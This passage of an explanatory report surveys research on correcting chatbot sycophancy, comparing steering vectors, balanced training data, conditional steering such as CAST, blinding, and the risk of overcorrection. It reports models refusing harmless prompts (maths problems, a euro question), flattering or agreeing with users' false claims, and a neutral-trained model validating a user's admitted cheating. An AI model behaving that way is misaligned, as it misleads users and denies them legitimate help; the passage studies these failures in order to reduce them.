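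Other steering experiments showed no sign that the model had stopped recognizing facts. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues reduced sycophancy in two larger models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, using vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. Other researchers had built these vectors without any examples of sycophancy. To check for overcorrection, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. The model gave the correct fact in all 16 cases when steered with the Skeptic vector, the Judge vector or a vector built specifically for sycophancy. With the Devil's Advocate vector, three cases remained unresolved.

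This result conflicts less with Kong and colleagues' example than it seems to. An AI grader checked only whether the correct fact appeared in the answer, so the awkward reply about 2 + 2 would probably have passed. Eight true claims are also too few to rule out a fairly common problem. A model that mishandled 30 percent of true claims would still have about a 6 percent chance of getting all eight right.

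Some of the reduction in Qwen's sycophancy may have had little to do with skepticism. Random vectors of the same strength also reduced it, by an average of 0.76 on the researchers' scale, which was roughly a third to a half of the effect of the three critical roles. Disturbing Qwen in almost any direction apparently made it less likely to agree. Random vectors had much less effect on Gemma.

### Why one vector can push answers the wrong way

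A vector describes an average difference, and adding it can have the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments in which vectors built by averaging shifted behavior the wrong way on 30 to 50 percent of inputs. If most of the refusals used to build a vector begin with "I", as in "I can't help with that", the vector will partly encode a preference for starting with "I". On a request that the model would have refused with "Sorry", adding the vector could then produce "I'd be happy to help".

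Azizi and colleagues propose that small parts of the vector do most of the damage. They defined a loss $L$ that is low when the model starts its answer with a word typical of the intended behavior, then estimated how sharply that loss curves as the vector changes:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial v_i\, \partial v_j}.$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues are "sharp" directions. Later layers greatly amplify a small push along them, by amounts that vary from one input to the next. To clean a vector, the researchers subtracted its components along the 15 sharpest directions, $e_1$ to $e_{15}$:

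$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{15}(e_i \cdot v)\,e_i.$$

Cleaning barely changed the vector, since the sharp part made up only 1 to 5 percent of its squared length, but it had a much larger effect on the models' answers. Before cleaning, a vector meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests cut the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 78 to as little as 36 percent, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 62 to as little as 24 percent. With the cleaned vector, the rates were 88–98 percent for Qwen and 74–76 percent for Llama, depending on the layer. Reversing the original vector worked less well than cleaning it. Across sentiment, sycophancy and refusal, the cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 comparisons of written answers.

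The evidence about the sharp directions themselves is weaker. Steering along the sharp part alone shifted the first word the wrong way on 53 to 100 percent of inputs across 36 combinations of model, behavior and layer. But random directions usually did so on 60 to 86 percent, so the sharp part was often no worse than a random direction. It was clearly worse in some cases, such as refusal in Llama, where it shifted the first word the wrong way on every input. The researchers also built each vector from only 20 pairs of examples, which may have made the original vectors unusually poor. Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples tolerated stronger steering.

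It is hard to spot a bad vector before using it. Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviors and found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how much the examples with and without a behavior differed and how well the vector worked. The type of behavior mattered more. Steering expressed personality traits slightly better than an instruction did (90.8 against 87.9) but imitated public figures much worse (51.4 against 89.1). A vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it is a poor way to supply facts about a particular person, such as Marie Curie.

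You can't reliably predict a vector's effect from its name either. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma by steering toward a role called Contrarian, but in Qwen they had to steer away from that role.

### Forecasting and limiting side effects

Even when a steering vector moves the intended behavior in the right direction, it usually changes other behaviors too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models along directions for about 50 behaviors and had an AI judge score the answers on 67 behaviors. They detected side effects in 33 to 50 percent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors they tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. A typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

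These counts overstate the number of separate problems. About 64 percent of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate and proactive or more terse. A more elaborate answer may score higher on initiative, depth and several other behaviors at once. Still, roughly half of the side effects remained after the researchers removed this pattern.

The similarity between two steering vectors' directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects, so it is of limited use to developers trying to predict them. One reason is that the similarity is the same whichever vector is used for steering, but the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

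Ong and colleagues built a better forecast from ordinary, unsteered answers. They first fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts how an activation at the steered layer will appear several layers later. They then trained a probe $r_j$ to recognize behavior $j$ at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering behavior $i$ on behavior $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j.$$

A positive value means that behavior $j$ is predicted to increase. For the 10 percent of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting the size of effects, where knowing which behaviors tend to change under any steering worked better. A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but it can't replace the tests because at least a fifth of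 these directions were wrong.

Another approach is to choose a less disruptive way of steering. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, rescale each activation to length 1 and look for a new activation $x$ that has the desired alignment $\alpha$ with a target direction $d$. Among all the candidates, their method, COAST, seeks the one that minimizes

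$$(x-h)^{\top}\Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \text{subject to } \lVert x\rVert = 1 \text{ and } d\cdot x = \alpha.$$

The researchers estimate the matrix $\Sigma$ from ordinary text. It penalizes changes more strongly along directions the model uses heavily. They tested the method by steering four models to comply with harmful requests while measuring accuracy on unrelated tasks. At the same rate of compliance, accuracy was up to 20 percent higher than with plain vector addition, and the method slowed the models by 0.9 to 4 percent.

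Most of that benefit seems to come from rotating the activation without changing its length. Slerp, a simpler rotation method, had average accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of COAST's on every model. Neither method prevents overcorrection of the targeted behavior, because both rely on the developer to choose the desired alignment. If the developer pushes too strongly against agreement, a model steered with COAST may keep its mathematical ability but still object to true statements.

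### Does less sycophancy bring more refusal?

If agreeing with a bad plan and helping with a harmful request both come from an eagerness to please, correcting sycophancy should also strengthen refusal, perhaps too much. The experiments on emotional arousal offer some support, since the same direction affected both sycophancy and refusal. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* and found that the two often changed separately.

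One study of three Qwen3.5 models used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler features, to find the feature most associated with sycophantic answers. Adjusting this feature while the models ran confirmed that it affected sycophancy, but not equally in both directions. In the smallest model, pushing toward the feature made 87.7 percent of independent answers sycophantic, while an equal push away made only 57.4 percent of sycophantic answers independent. A developer therefore can't assume that an equal push in the opposite direction will undo a correction.

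For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues added the sycophancy feature while fine-tuning on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones, then removed it. Because the feature already supplied some of the sycophancy, fine-tuning needed to change the weights less to produce it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, this method reduced sycophancy in the largest model by 53.5 percentage points, or 62 percent, but increased refusal of a set of harmful requests by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal fell by 7.1. Random features sometimes increased refusal as much as the sycophancy feature did.

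The link was clearer when a user put pressure on the model. Wang and colleagues added a short appeal, such as praise or disappointment, to each harmful request. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers had reduced the largest model's refusal of these requests by 27.7 points, and adding the feature during training recovered 26.4 of those points. The other two models also improved, though the researchers revised some of the training recipes along the way and consider those exploratory.

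This is good evidence that reducing sycophancy does not simply lead to more refusal. It is weaker evidence about over-refusal, because all the requests in the refusal tests were harmful. The comparison also starts from models that training had made more sycophantic, and the main results come from changing the weights. Steering a finished chatbot's activations as it runs could have different effects.

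### From small open models to products

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 35 billion weights, several of them from 2024. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a much more capable commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, then built a vector for each emotion from the activations. The vectors represent concepts and don't imply that the model feels anything. Steering against the vectors for positive emotions made Claude less sycophantic but also harsher.

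So one direction can affect several qualities in a commercial model, too. The harshness is a side effect rather than reflexive disagreement. The steering strengths and error rates from small models are unlikely to carry over to commercial ones, because even models of similar size differed widely in these experiments. There is also no clear trend with size. The largest Qwen model avoided the loss of refusal seen in the smallest, but Ong and colleagues detected more side effects in Gemma-3-12B than in Gemma-3-4B.

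The companies mentioned prompts and training, but not steering, when they explained the ChatGPT and Grok corrections described earlier. A fixed steering vector is cruder than either because it pushes the model the same way whether the user is right or wrong, while a model following an instruction can take the facts into account. Steering experiments therefore probably exaggerate how easily a well-written prompt or varied training data would cause the opposite failure.

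## Choosing the size and reach of a correction

Prompts and training are less convenient to adjust than steering strength, but a developer can still make several versions of the same correction, such as a mild and a firm prompt instruction, or copies of a model trained with smaller and larger penalties. Comparing the versions shows how much the opposite failure increases with each further reduction in the target failure. The developer can also consider whether the correction has to apply everywhere.

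### Choosing the strength

The procedure has five steps and starts with the written limits discussed earlier.

1. Write down a limit for the target failure and another for the opposite failure.
2. Make several versions of the correction, from weak to strong, and keep the uncorrected model for comparison.
3. Measure both errors for every version on the same test conversations, and plot one against the other.
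4. Choose the weakest version that meets the limit for the target failure, provided it also stays within the limit for the opposite failure.
5. Test that version again on conversations that played no part in the choice.

In this invented example, a chatbot gives in to 40 percent of users who insist on something false and rejects 3 percent of correct claims that come with good evidence. The developer sets limits of 15 percent for giving in and 8 percent for rejecting correct claims, then trains four versions with increasingly strong penalties for sycophancy. The last column assumes that 800 of every 1,000 users who make a claim are right.

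| Strength | Gives in to a mistaken user (%) | Rejects a correct claim (%) | Errors per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 3 | 104 |
| 1 | 24 | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | 13 | 6 | 74 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 104 |
| 4 | 6 | 21 | 180 |

Strength 2 is the weakest version that meets the target, and it stays within the other limit. Strength 3 overcorrects and makes as many total errors as the uncorrected model. A developer who measured only how often the model gives in would have chosen strength 4, the worst of the five.

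Each increase in strength gives a worse trade-off than the one before. Going from no correction to strength 1 reduces giving in by 16 points and increases wrongful rejection by 1 point, while going from strength 3 to strength 4 reduces giving in by only 2 points and increases wrongful rejection by 10. The weakest adequate version is also the safest choice because side effects tend to grow with strength, and the developer won't have tests for all of them.

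The final check on fresh conversations is necessary because the chosen version may have scored well partly by luck. If the developer tested 500 correct claims and measured a rate of 6 percent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 8 percent. If the fresh conversations then give 9 percent, the developer shouldn't try strengths of 1.9, 1.8 and so on against the same set until one passes, because a set used to choose a version can't also serve as an independent check on it. If no version satisfies both limits, the developer has to find a better method, narrow the correction or openly revise a limit.

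The test should also allow full-length replies, as *Room to Reconsider* recommends, since cutting them short can exaggerate the trade-off.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* compares seven steering strengths on Llama-3-8B. On topics such as cats versus dogs, the unsteered model agreed with whichever side the user took about 93 percent of the time. That fell to 33 percent at a strength of 1 and 9 percent at 2. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell from about 96 percent to 78 and 72 percent at the same two strengths. At a strength of 4, many replies were unusable. A developer who required at least 90 percent agreement with true statements would have to reject both 1 and 2. Only six topics had a clear factual answer, so the percentages for true statements are rough.

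Eliminating a behavior isn't always the right target. People who ask for advice about their relationships have sometimes behaved well, so a model that never approves would be as useless to them as one that always does. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, therefore tried to match how often human advisers endorsed what the person had done. They tuned their training settings on questions they kept out of both training and evaluation. The average gap between the models' endorsement rates and the human advisers' fell from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. But the comparison leaves out neutral answers, so for Qwen3-8B before this training, it covers only the 11.5 percent of answers that took a clear side.

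### Balancing the training data

In training, the mix of examples partly determines how far a correction goes. If the user is wrong in every example, as in the earlier case of 10,000 conversations, the model can succeed by always disagreeing. The remedy is to include examples in which the user is right.

Suppose a share $s$ of the training pairs show a user who is wrong, and the rest show a user who is right. A model that always disagrees matches the preferred answer in a share $s$ of the pairs, and one that always agrees matches it in $1-s$. The better of these two lazy rules succeeds at a rate of

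$$\max(s,\ 1-s),$$

which is lowest, at 50 percent, when both kinds of user are equally common.

Suppose the model can tell true claims from false ones 70 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the users in the data are wrong, always disagreeing succeeds 90 percent of the time and checking the claim only 70 percent, so training favors always disagreeing. With balanced pairs, always disagreeing succeeds only 50 percent of the time, so training favors checking. Balance therefore matters most on subjects the model knows poorly.

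Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, built balanced preference pairs from trivia questions. Each question had one pair in which the user believed a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrected it, and another in which the user believed the right answer and the preferred reply agreed. Pandey says this balance was meant to keep the model from collapsing into "always disagree". After direct preference optimization on 1,000 pairs, sycophancy fell from 28 to 2 percent in Mistral-7B and from 52 to 28 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

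The fall in Mistral's sycophancy rate is too large to be chance, even if the rates come from only the 50 questions that Pandey held out. But sycophancy rates can't show whether the balancing worked. Testing that would require measuring how often the trained models contradicted users who were right, ideally compared with a model trained on unbalanced pairs.

In another of Pandey's experiments, disabling a small set of attention heads, components that carry information between words, raised Gemma's sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent but barely changed its accuracy at judging isolated statements, which went from 69 to 70 percent. The model could still tell true from false when it gave in. Training against sycophancy may therefore only have to make the model act on a distinction it can already draw, which should be easier than teaching it new facts.

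Data can also be lopsided toward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) points out that if most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will rightly prefer replies that agree, and the model may still learn that agreement itself earns a reward. Removing an obvious bias doesn't guarantee success either. Blank and colleagues found that when exactly one of two answers in OLMo 3's training data endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. Training on those data still made the model more sycophantic.

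Even successful training may help with one error more than the other. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) describes fine-tuning models that answer questions about audio recordings. The training reduced how often they adopted misleading feedback, but improved their use of correct feedback less. A model can resist a bad suggestion just by keeping its answer, but it may have to go back to the recording and find its own mistake to benefit from a good one.

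Personal conflicts have no answer key to balance a correction against. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a model identify the people affected by a conflict and simulate whether each of them, or the user, would veto a given reply. They then trained Qwen3-8B to favor replies that nobody vetoed. On Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the rate of siding with the poster fell from 75.0 to 34.1 percent. The trained model also blamed more posters whom readers had cleared, which is the opposite failure. But on conflicts told once from each side, it wrongly cleared both narrators about as often as it wrongly blamed both, so it showed no lean toward blame there.

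Training a model to stay neutral may not avoid both errors. When the same researchers tried it, the model took a clear position in only 0.6 percent of its replies to people who described harmful actions or plans. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the model answered that the user's feelings were valid and never addressed the cheating.

### Narrowing the reach

Most of the harm a broad correction can do falls on conversations that had no problem. A developer can avoid much of it by applying the correction only when some condition holds. Let $t$ be the share of problem conversations that meet the condition and $f$ the share of other conversations that meet it by mistake. With $p$, $q$ and $r$ as before, the correction creates more failures than it removes when

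$$f\,q\,(1-p) > t\,r\,p.$$

A harmful correction can become useful if it applies only to conversations that meet some condition, even if that condition is mediocre at identifying the problem. In the example from the opening section, a correction applied to 100 million conversations repaired 400,000 and spoiled 497,500. With a condition that catches 90 percent of the problem conversations and 5 percent of the rest, the correction repairs 360,000 and spoils about 25,000.

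This is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that conversations caught by mistake are no easier to spoil than others, though they will often resemble the ones the correction was meant for. A condition can also fail in different ways depending on what it uses. The examples in the table are invented.

| Narrowed by | Example | When the condition is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A classifier sends risky biology questions to a more cautious model | A student gets a worse answer, or a dangerous request reaches the ordinary model |
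| Product | A brevity rule applies only in a programming tool | Someone who uses the tool to write an essay gets clipped paragraphs |
| Model | An instruction against a verbal habit goes only to the model that has it | The next model keeps an instruction it doesn't need, or loses one it does |
| User | Approved security researchers meet fewer refusals | The model refuses an honest researcher without credentials, or helps an impostor |

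A developer always knows which product and model are running, so limiting a correction to one of them is reliable but crude. OpenAI used this kind of narrow fix when it added an instruction against goblins to its programming tool. Limiting a correction by topic or user requires a judgment that will sometimes be wrong, and the effect of a mistake depends on how the system responds. When Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 flag a harmless request, a less capable model answers it. This is usually better for the user than a refusal, though a biologist who gets the weaker model all day may disagree.

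#### Steering only when a condition holds

Activation steering can include its own condition. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, compared the model's activations with a second vector $c$, which they built from harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal vector $v$ takes effect only if the comparison passes a threshold $\theta$:

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad g(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the similarity of } h \text{ to } c \text{ passes } \theta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

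They tested the method, known as CAST, on 450 harmful and 500 ordinary prompts.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before (%) | After (%) | Harmless prompts refused, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Steering without the condition made the models refuse far more harmless prompts, including a request to name two countries that use the euro. (With the condition, Qwen answered, though its list of countries began with the European Union.)

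The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught. Half of their training set was harmful, whereas real traffic is mostly harmless. If 1 percent of requests were harmful, Qwen's figures imply that it would refuse about 450 more harmful requests per 100,000 requests, but also about 2,200 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least five times as bad as a needless refusal. A developer can use the formula given earlier to choose a threshold based on its own traffic and how bad it considers each kind of error.

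CAST did much worse in *AlphaSteer* (2025), where its condition apparently misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests. Accuracy on two mathematics tests fell to zero in all three models. On grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 96 percent. Yet the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered fell by only 2.4 to 5.6 points. XSTest is built around alarming words, so it couldn't reveal a condition triggered by mathematics. CAST was a rival to the method *AlphaSteer* proposes, and such a complete failure suggests a badly set condition more than an unavoidable flaw.

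In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested several steering methods on prompts close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. They started with 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, five harmless prompts with the same structure and five harmless prompts that reused the request's alarming words. The table averages their results over four small models.

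| Method | Harmful requests and variants refused (%) | Similar harmless prompts not refused (%) | Change in general knowledge score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30 | 98 | – |
| Steering everywhere | 90 | 52 | −16.5 |
| CAST | 73 | 80 | −1.3 |
| AdaSteer | 85 | 83 | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 80 | 90 | −7.0 |

All three selective methods left far more harmless prompts alone than steering everywhere did, but they caught fewer harmful ones. With CAST, the models wrongly refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, whereas the models that Lee and colleagues tested refused only 2 to 6 percent of ordinary harmless prompts. General knowledge scores did not reveal this problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered the score by 0.07 points, while the share of these similar prompts it left alone fell by 26.3 points. A developer therefore needs test cases that fall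 just outside the condition.

AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust the steering to each prompt instead of switching it on or off. AdaSteer varies it according to an estimate of how harmful the prompt is. AlphaSteer multiplies each activation by a matrix that reduces the activations of ordinary prompts to almost nothing and turns those of harmful prompts into a push toward refusal. Its effect still depends on which prompts its designers treated as ordinary. With AlphaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B refused 26 percent of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, mainly those that shared the structure of a harmful request.

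A condition might also help with sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found that flattering agreement and agreement with facts produced clearly different patterns of activation, even though the steering vector pushed against both equally. A condition could perhaps use that difference to apply the vector only to flattering agreement.

#### Withholding information instead of asking the model to ignore it

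If a model favors the user because it knows which side the user is on, the developer can remove that information and leave the rest of the model's behavior alone. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared this with telling the model to be fair. They used 60 disputes between people such as roommates or neighbors. Each prompt contained both sides' full accounts, labeled to show which was the user's, and the model had to answer "You" or "Them".

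Without any instruction, labeling an account as the user's raised GPT-4.1's log-odds of siding with it by 9.34 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. When Christian and Mazor told the model not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favor, the difference became −5.94, so the model was now less likely to side with an account if it was the user's. The instruction had shifted the log-odds by about 15.3, when a shift of 9.3 would have removed the bias. Qwen2.5-7B started at 16.10 and stayed above 11 under every instruction, so the same wording that overcorrected GPT-4.1 left most of Qwen2.5-7B's bias in place. Forcing a one-word answer probably exaggerates these swings compared with an ordinary reply.

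For the blinded version, the researchers replaced the labels with neutral ones such as "Person D" and "Person Q". A fresh copy of the model judged the relabeled dispute, and the original model saw that verdict before giving its own. This brought both tested models' answers closer to those of a truly blind model than any instruction did. Some bias remained because the models could overrule the verdict. GPT-4.1 followed it 83 percent of the time when it favored the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Using the blind verdict directly would remove that bias, but it would also ignore anything relevant about who the user is.

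The method fails if the redaction removes the wrong details. Christian and Mazor wrote the redactions for that test themselves. In a related experiment on decisions such as loans and scholarships, they let the models remove race and gender themselves. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33 percent of its redacted prompts when told to ignore race and gender, and the models sometimes left out the question. Removing too much can be just as harmful, since a person's sex, which should not affect a loan decision, may matter for a diagnosis. Each blind check also means running the model again, which adds cost and delay.

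Instructions also did poorly in that experiment. They reduced some of the average differences between groups, but moved individual decisions further from the ones the models made without demographic information. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 slightly favored men. It favored women by a wider margin when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender.

### Letting users choose the tone

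Some complaints persist because people want different things. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want a warmth of 3 on a ten-point scale and half want 7. A default of 5 leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied, and moving it in either direction pleases one half and annoys the other. Letting users choose between two settings solves the problem, and the developer doesn't have to guess who wants which. The same is true of length, formatting and emojis.

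A setting can't resolve a disagreement about facts, because a user's preferences don't change whether, for example, two medicines are safe together. The fact that people like an answer also isn't a reliable sign that it is good for them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them higher, even though the flattery made them less willing to repair a conflict. A switch for how often the model agrees would let the people most drawn to flattery turn the correction off. Similarly, someone making a harmful request could use a setting to turn off the safeguard meant to stop them.

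Tone and substance are hard to separate in practice. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained made more factual errors, and the creature metaphors from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality spread to conversations that didn't use that personality. A developer that offers settings should therefore hold each one to the same limits on sycophancy, wrongful rejection and refusal. Four personalities with three levels of warmth make twelve combinations to test. The default still needs the most care, because many people will never open the settings menu.

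### Explaining reasons instead of adding rules

All these ways of narrowing a correction require someone to think of the right condition in advance. A developer can instead explain a rule's purpose to the model and rely on the model to recognize the exceptions.

Anthropic took this approach in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. The document replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways. In it, Anthropic warns against training a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't help the person. The model might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs, and carry that attitude into other conversations. This prediction about how training generalizes resembles the finding that training on harmful requests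 can make a model refuse mathematics problems.

OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when it reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The most basic is to understand what people want and help them pursue it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company also dropped most of its detailed style rules and added a section on using context to work out what a person wants. OpenAI said in its announcement that models need good judgment in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". Having fewer standing style rules should at least mean that fewer of them cause problems in conversations nobody anticipated.

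Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If he is right, the examples will do little to prevent overshoot, because a slightly too strict model and a well-adjusted one will both handle obvious cases correctly and differ only on close calls.

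Both companies kept firm rules for the most dangerous cases. Where a single harmful answer could be catastrophic, it makes sense for a company to deliberately accept many needless refusals to prevent it. A firm rule is also easier for outsiders to test, and users gain less by arguing with it. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, neither prompt against sycophancy helped much when the user presented an argument for a wrong answer. A model that can be argued into a mistake about trivia shouldn't have to rely on its judgment when someone offers clever reasons for helping with a weapon. But the rule must be narrow to keep needless refusals manageable. A company can ban help with making a pathogen more contagious without affecting many people, but a ban on discussing pathogens would affect every biology student.

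There is no good evidence yet that explaining the reasons for a correction reduces overshoot. Shapira and colleagues' assertive prompt asked models to treat a user's claims as "hypotheses to evaluate", which describes good judgment better than an order to disagree does, but it still roughly halved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on trivia. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that more detailed system prompts made models refuse more without reliably making them better at telling which requests to refuse. Both experiments used prompts, however, and a model may learn more from reasons during training. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released after publishing the constitution, still refused more legitimate cybersecurity requests than its predecessor did, but no one knows how a version trained on rules without reasons would have compared.

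A developer could test whether explaining rules helps by training two copies of the same model, one on a list of rules and the other on the same rules with their reasons. The developer would then measure needless refusals and harmful answers in situations that neither document mentions. If the reasons help, the second copy should make fewer needless refusals without giving more harmful answers. If it makes fewer of one error and more of the other, the reasons have only changed how readily the model refuses.

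## Releasing a correction and deciding when to correct again

Developers can't test everything people will ask a chatbot, so they discover some of a correction's effects only after releasing it. If complaints follow, they can correct again, undo the change or wait. Correcting again too soon can make the chatbot alternate between opposite failures, even when no single correction looks excessive.

### How old information causes swings

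Let $e_t$ be the distance between a chatbot's behavior and the developer's target in round $t$, positive if the chatbot agrees too much and negative if it argues too much. In each round, the developer releases a correction meant to remove a share $k$ of that distance. If the developer knows the current distance, the next one is

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t.$$

With $k = 0.8$, the first correction shrinks a distance of 10 to 2, and the second shrinks it to 0.4. The chatbot passes the target only if $k$ exceeds 1, meaning the correction is larger than the error.

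Now suppose the developer's information is one round old, because ratings and complaints about the newest version haven't come in yet. The correction then depends on the previous distance:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-1}.$$

The table starts from a distance of 10, which had also been 10 the round before.

| Round | Current information, $k=0.8$ | Old information, $k=0.8$ | Old information, $k=0.5$ | Old information, $k=0.25$ |
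|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −1.3 | 1.1 |

When the developer's reports are one round out of date and $k = 0.8$, the first correction reduces the distance from 10 to 2. But the reports still show a distance of 10, so the developer removes another 8 and the chatbot ends up at −6. In the third round, the reports show a distance of 2, so the developer makes the chatbot argue even more, although users already find it too argumentative.

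To find where the swings begin, try a solution of the form $e_t = \lambda^t$. This gives $\lambda^2 - \lambda + k = 0$, so

$$\lambda = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4k}}{2}.$$

If $k$ is 1/4 or less, both solutions are real and lie between 0 and 1, and from this starting point the distance shrinks without crossing zero. If $k$ is above 1/4, the solutions are complex, so the distance oscillates, and the swings change in size by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$ each round. The swings die out if $k$ is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1. If $k$ is exactly 1, the chatbot repeats the cycle 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 forever.

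Whether these swings count as overshoots depends on the developer's limit. If the limit were 3 in either direction, the swings with a $k$ of 0.5 would never exceed it on the far side, but those with a $k$ of 0.8 would in rounds 2 and 3.

A developer can avoid the swings by making smaller corrections or by waiting for reports on the latest version. In this model, waiting works better. A developer who uses a $k$ of 0.8 but skips every second round reduces the distance to 0.4 by round 3, while one who uses a $k$ of 0.25 every round reduces it only to 3.1.

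This is only a mathematical model, and no one has measured $k$ for a chatbot. A developer who remembers the last correction can also subtract its expected effect from the old reports. This solves the problem if the expectation is accurate, but for prompts and training it often isn't, because the same line can have very different effects on two AI models.

In practice, corrections can come only weeks apart. OpenAI's three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 were separated by 23 and 27 days. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here* told readers that they might notice the latest change over the following few days, so part of each gap was spent delivering the update. Three weeks is probably long enough to learn that people dislike bullet points, but it may be too short to learn whether they have come to rely on bad advice.

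### Deming's funnel

Even current information can mislead a developer if it is noisy. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who worked on industrial quality, demonstrated this by dropping a marble through a funnel onto a target. The marble rolls a little after it lands, so it rarely stops exactly on the target. One strategy is to leave the funnel alone. Another is to move it after every drop to offset the miss, for example two inches to the right if the marble stops two inches to the left.

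Moving the funnel makes the results worse. Suppose the target is at zero, the funnel is at $f_t$, and the marble stops at $x_t = f_t + \varepsilon_t$, where the random errors $\varepsilon_t$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. After the adjustment, the funnel is at $f_t - x_t = -\varepsilon_t$, so the next marble stops at

$$x_{t+1} = \varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t,$$

which has variance $2\sigma^2$. The adjustment doubles the variance by adding the last random error to the next one. If the funnel moves by only a share $k$ of each miss, the variance eventually settles at $2\sigma^2/(2-k)$, an increase of just 14 percent when $k$ is 0.25.

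Deming called such adjustments tampering. *Tampering Dynamics*, by Georgantzas and Orsini, describes a conference room where people keep changing the thermostat based on how the room feels when they walk in, which makes the temperature vary more over the day. The Deming Institute's example of an organization that changes its policy in response to the latest employee satisfaction survey is a closer parallel to chatbots.

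For chatbots, much of the noise comes from the measurement. Suppose a chatbot gives in to 10 percent of mistaken users every week, and the developer checks a different sample of 400 such conversations each time. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so sampling alone could easily produce results between 7 and 13 percent. If the developer fully corrects for each week's result, the true rate, which had been constant, will start to vary by about 1.5 points.

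A control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s, helps avoid this. It marks the range of results to expect from a stable process, commonly three standard errors on either side of the average, or 5.5 to 14.5 percent in this example. The developer should investigate any result outside the range. If the results stay inside the range but 10 percent is too high, the developer needs to improve the model rather than react to individual weeks.

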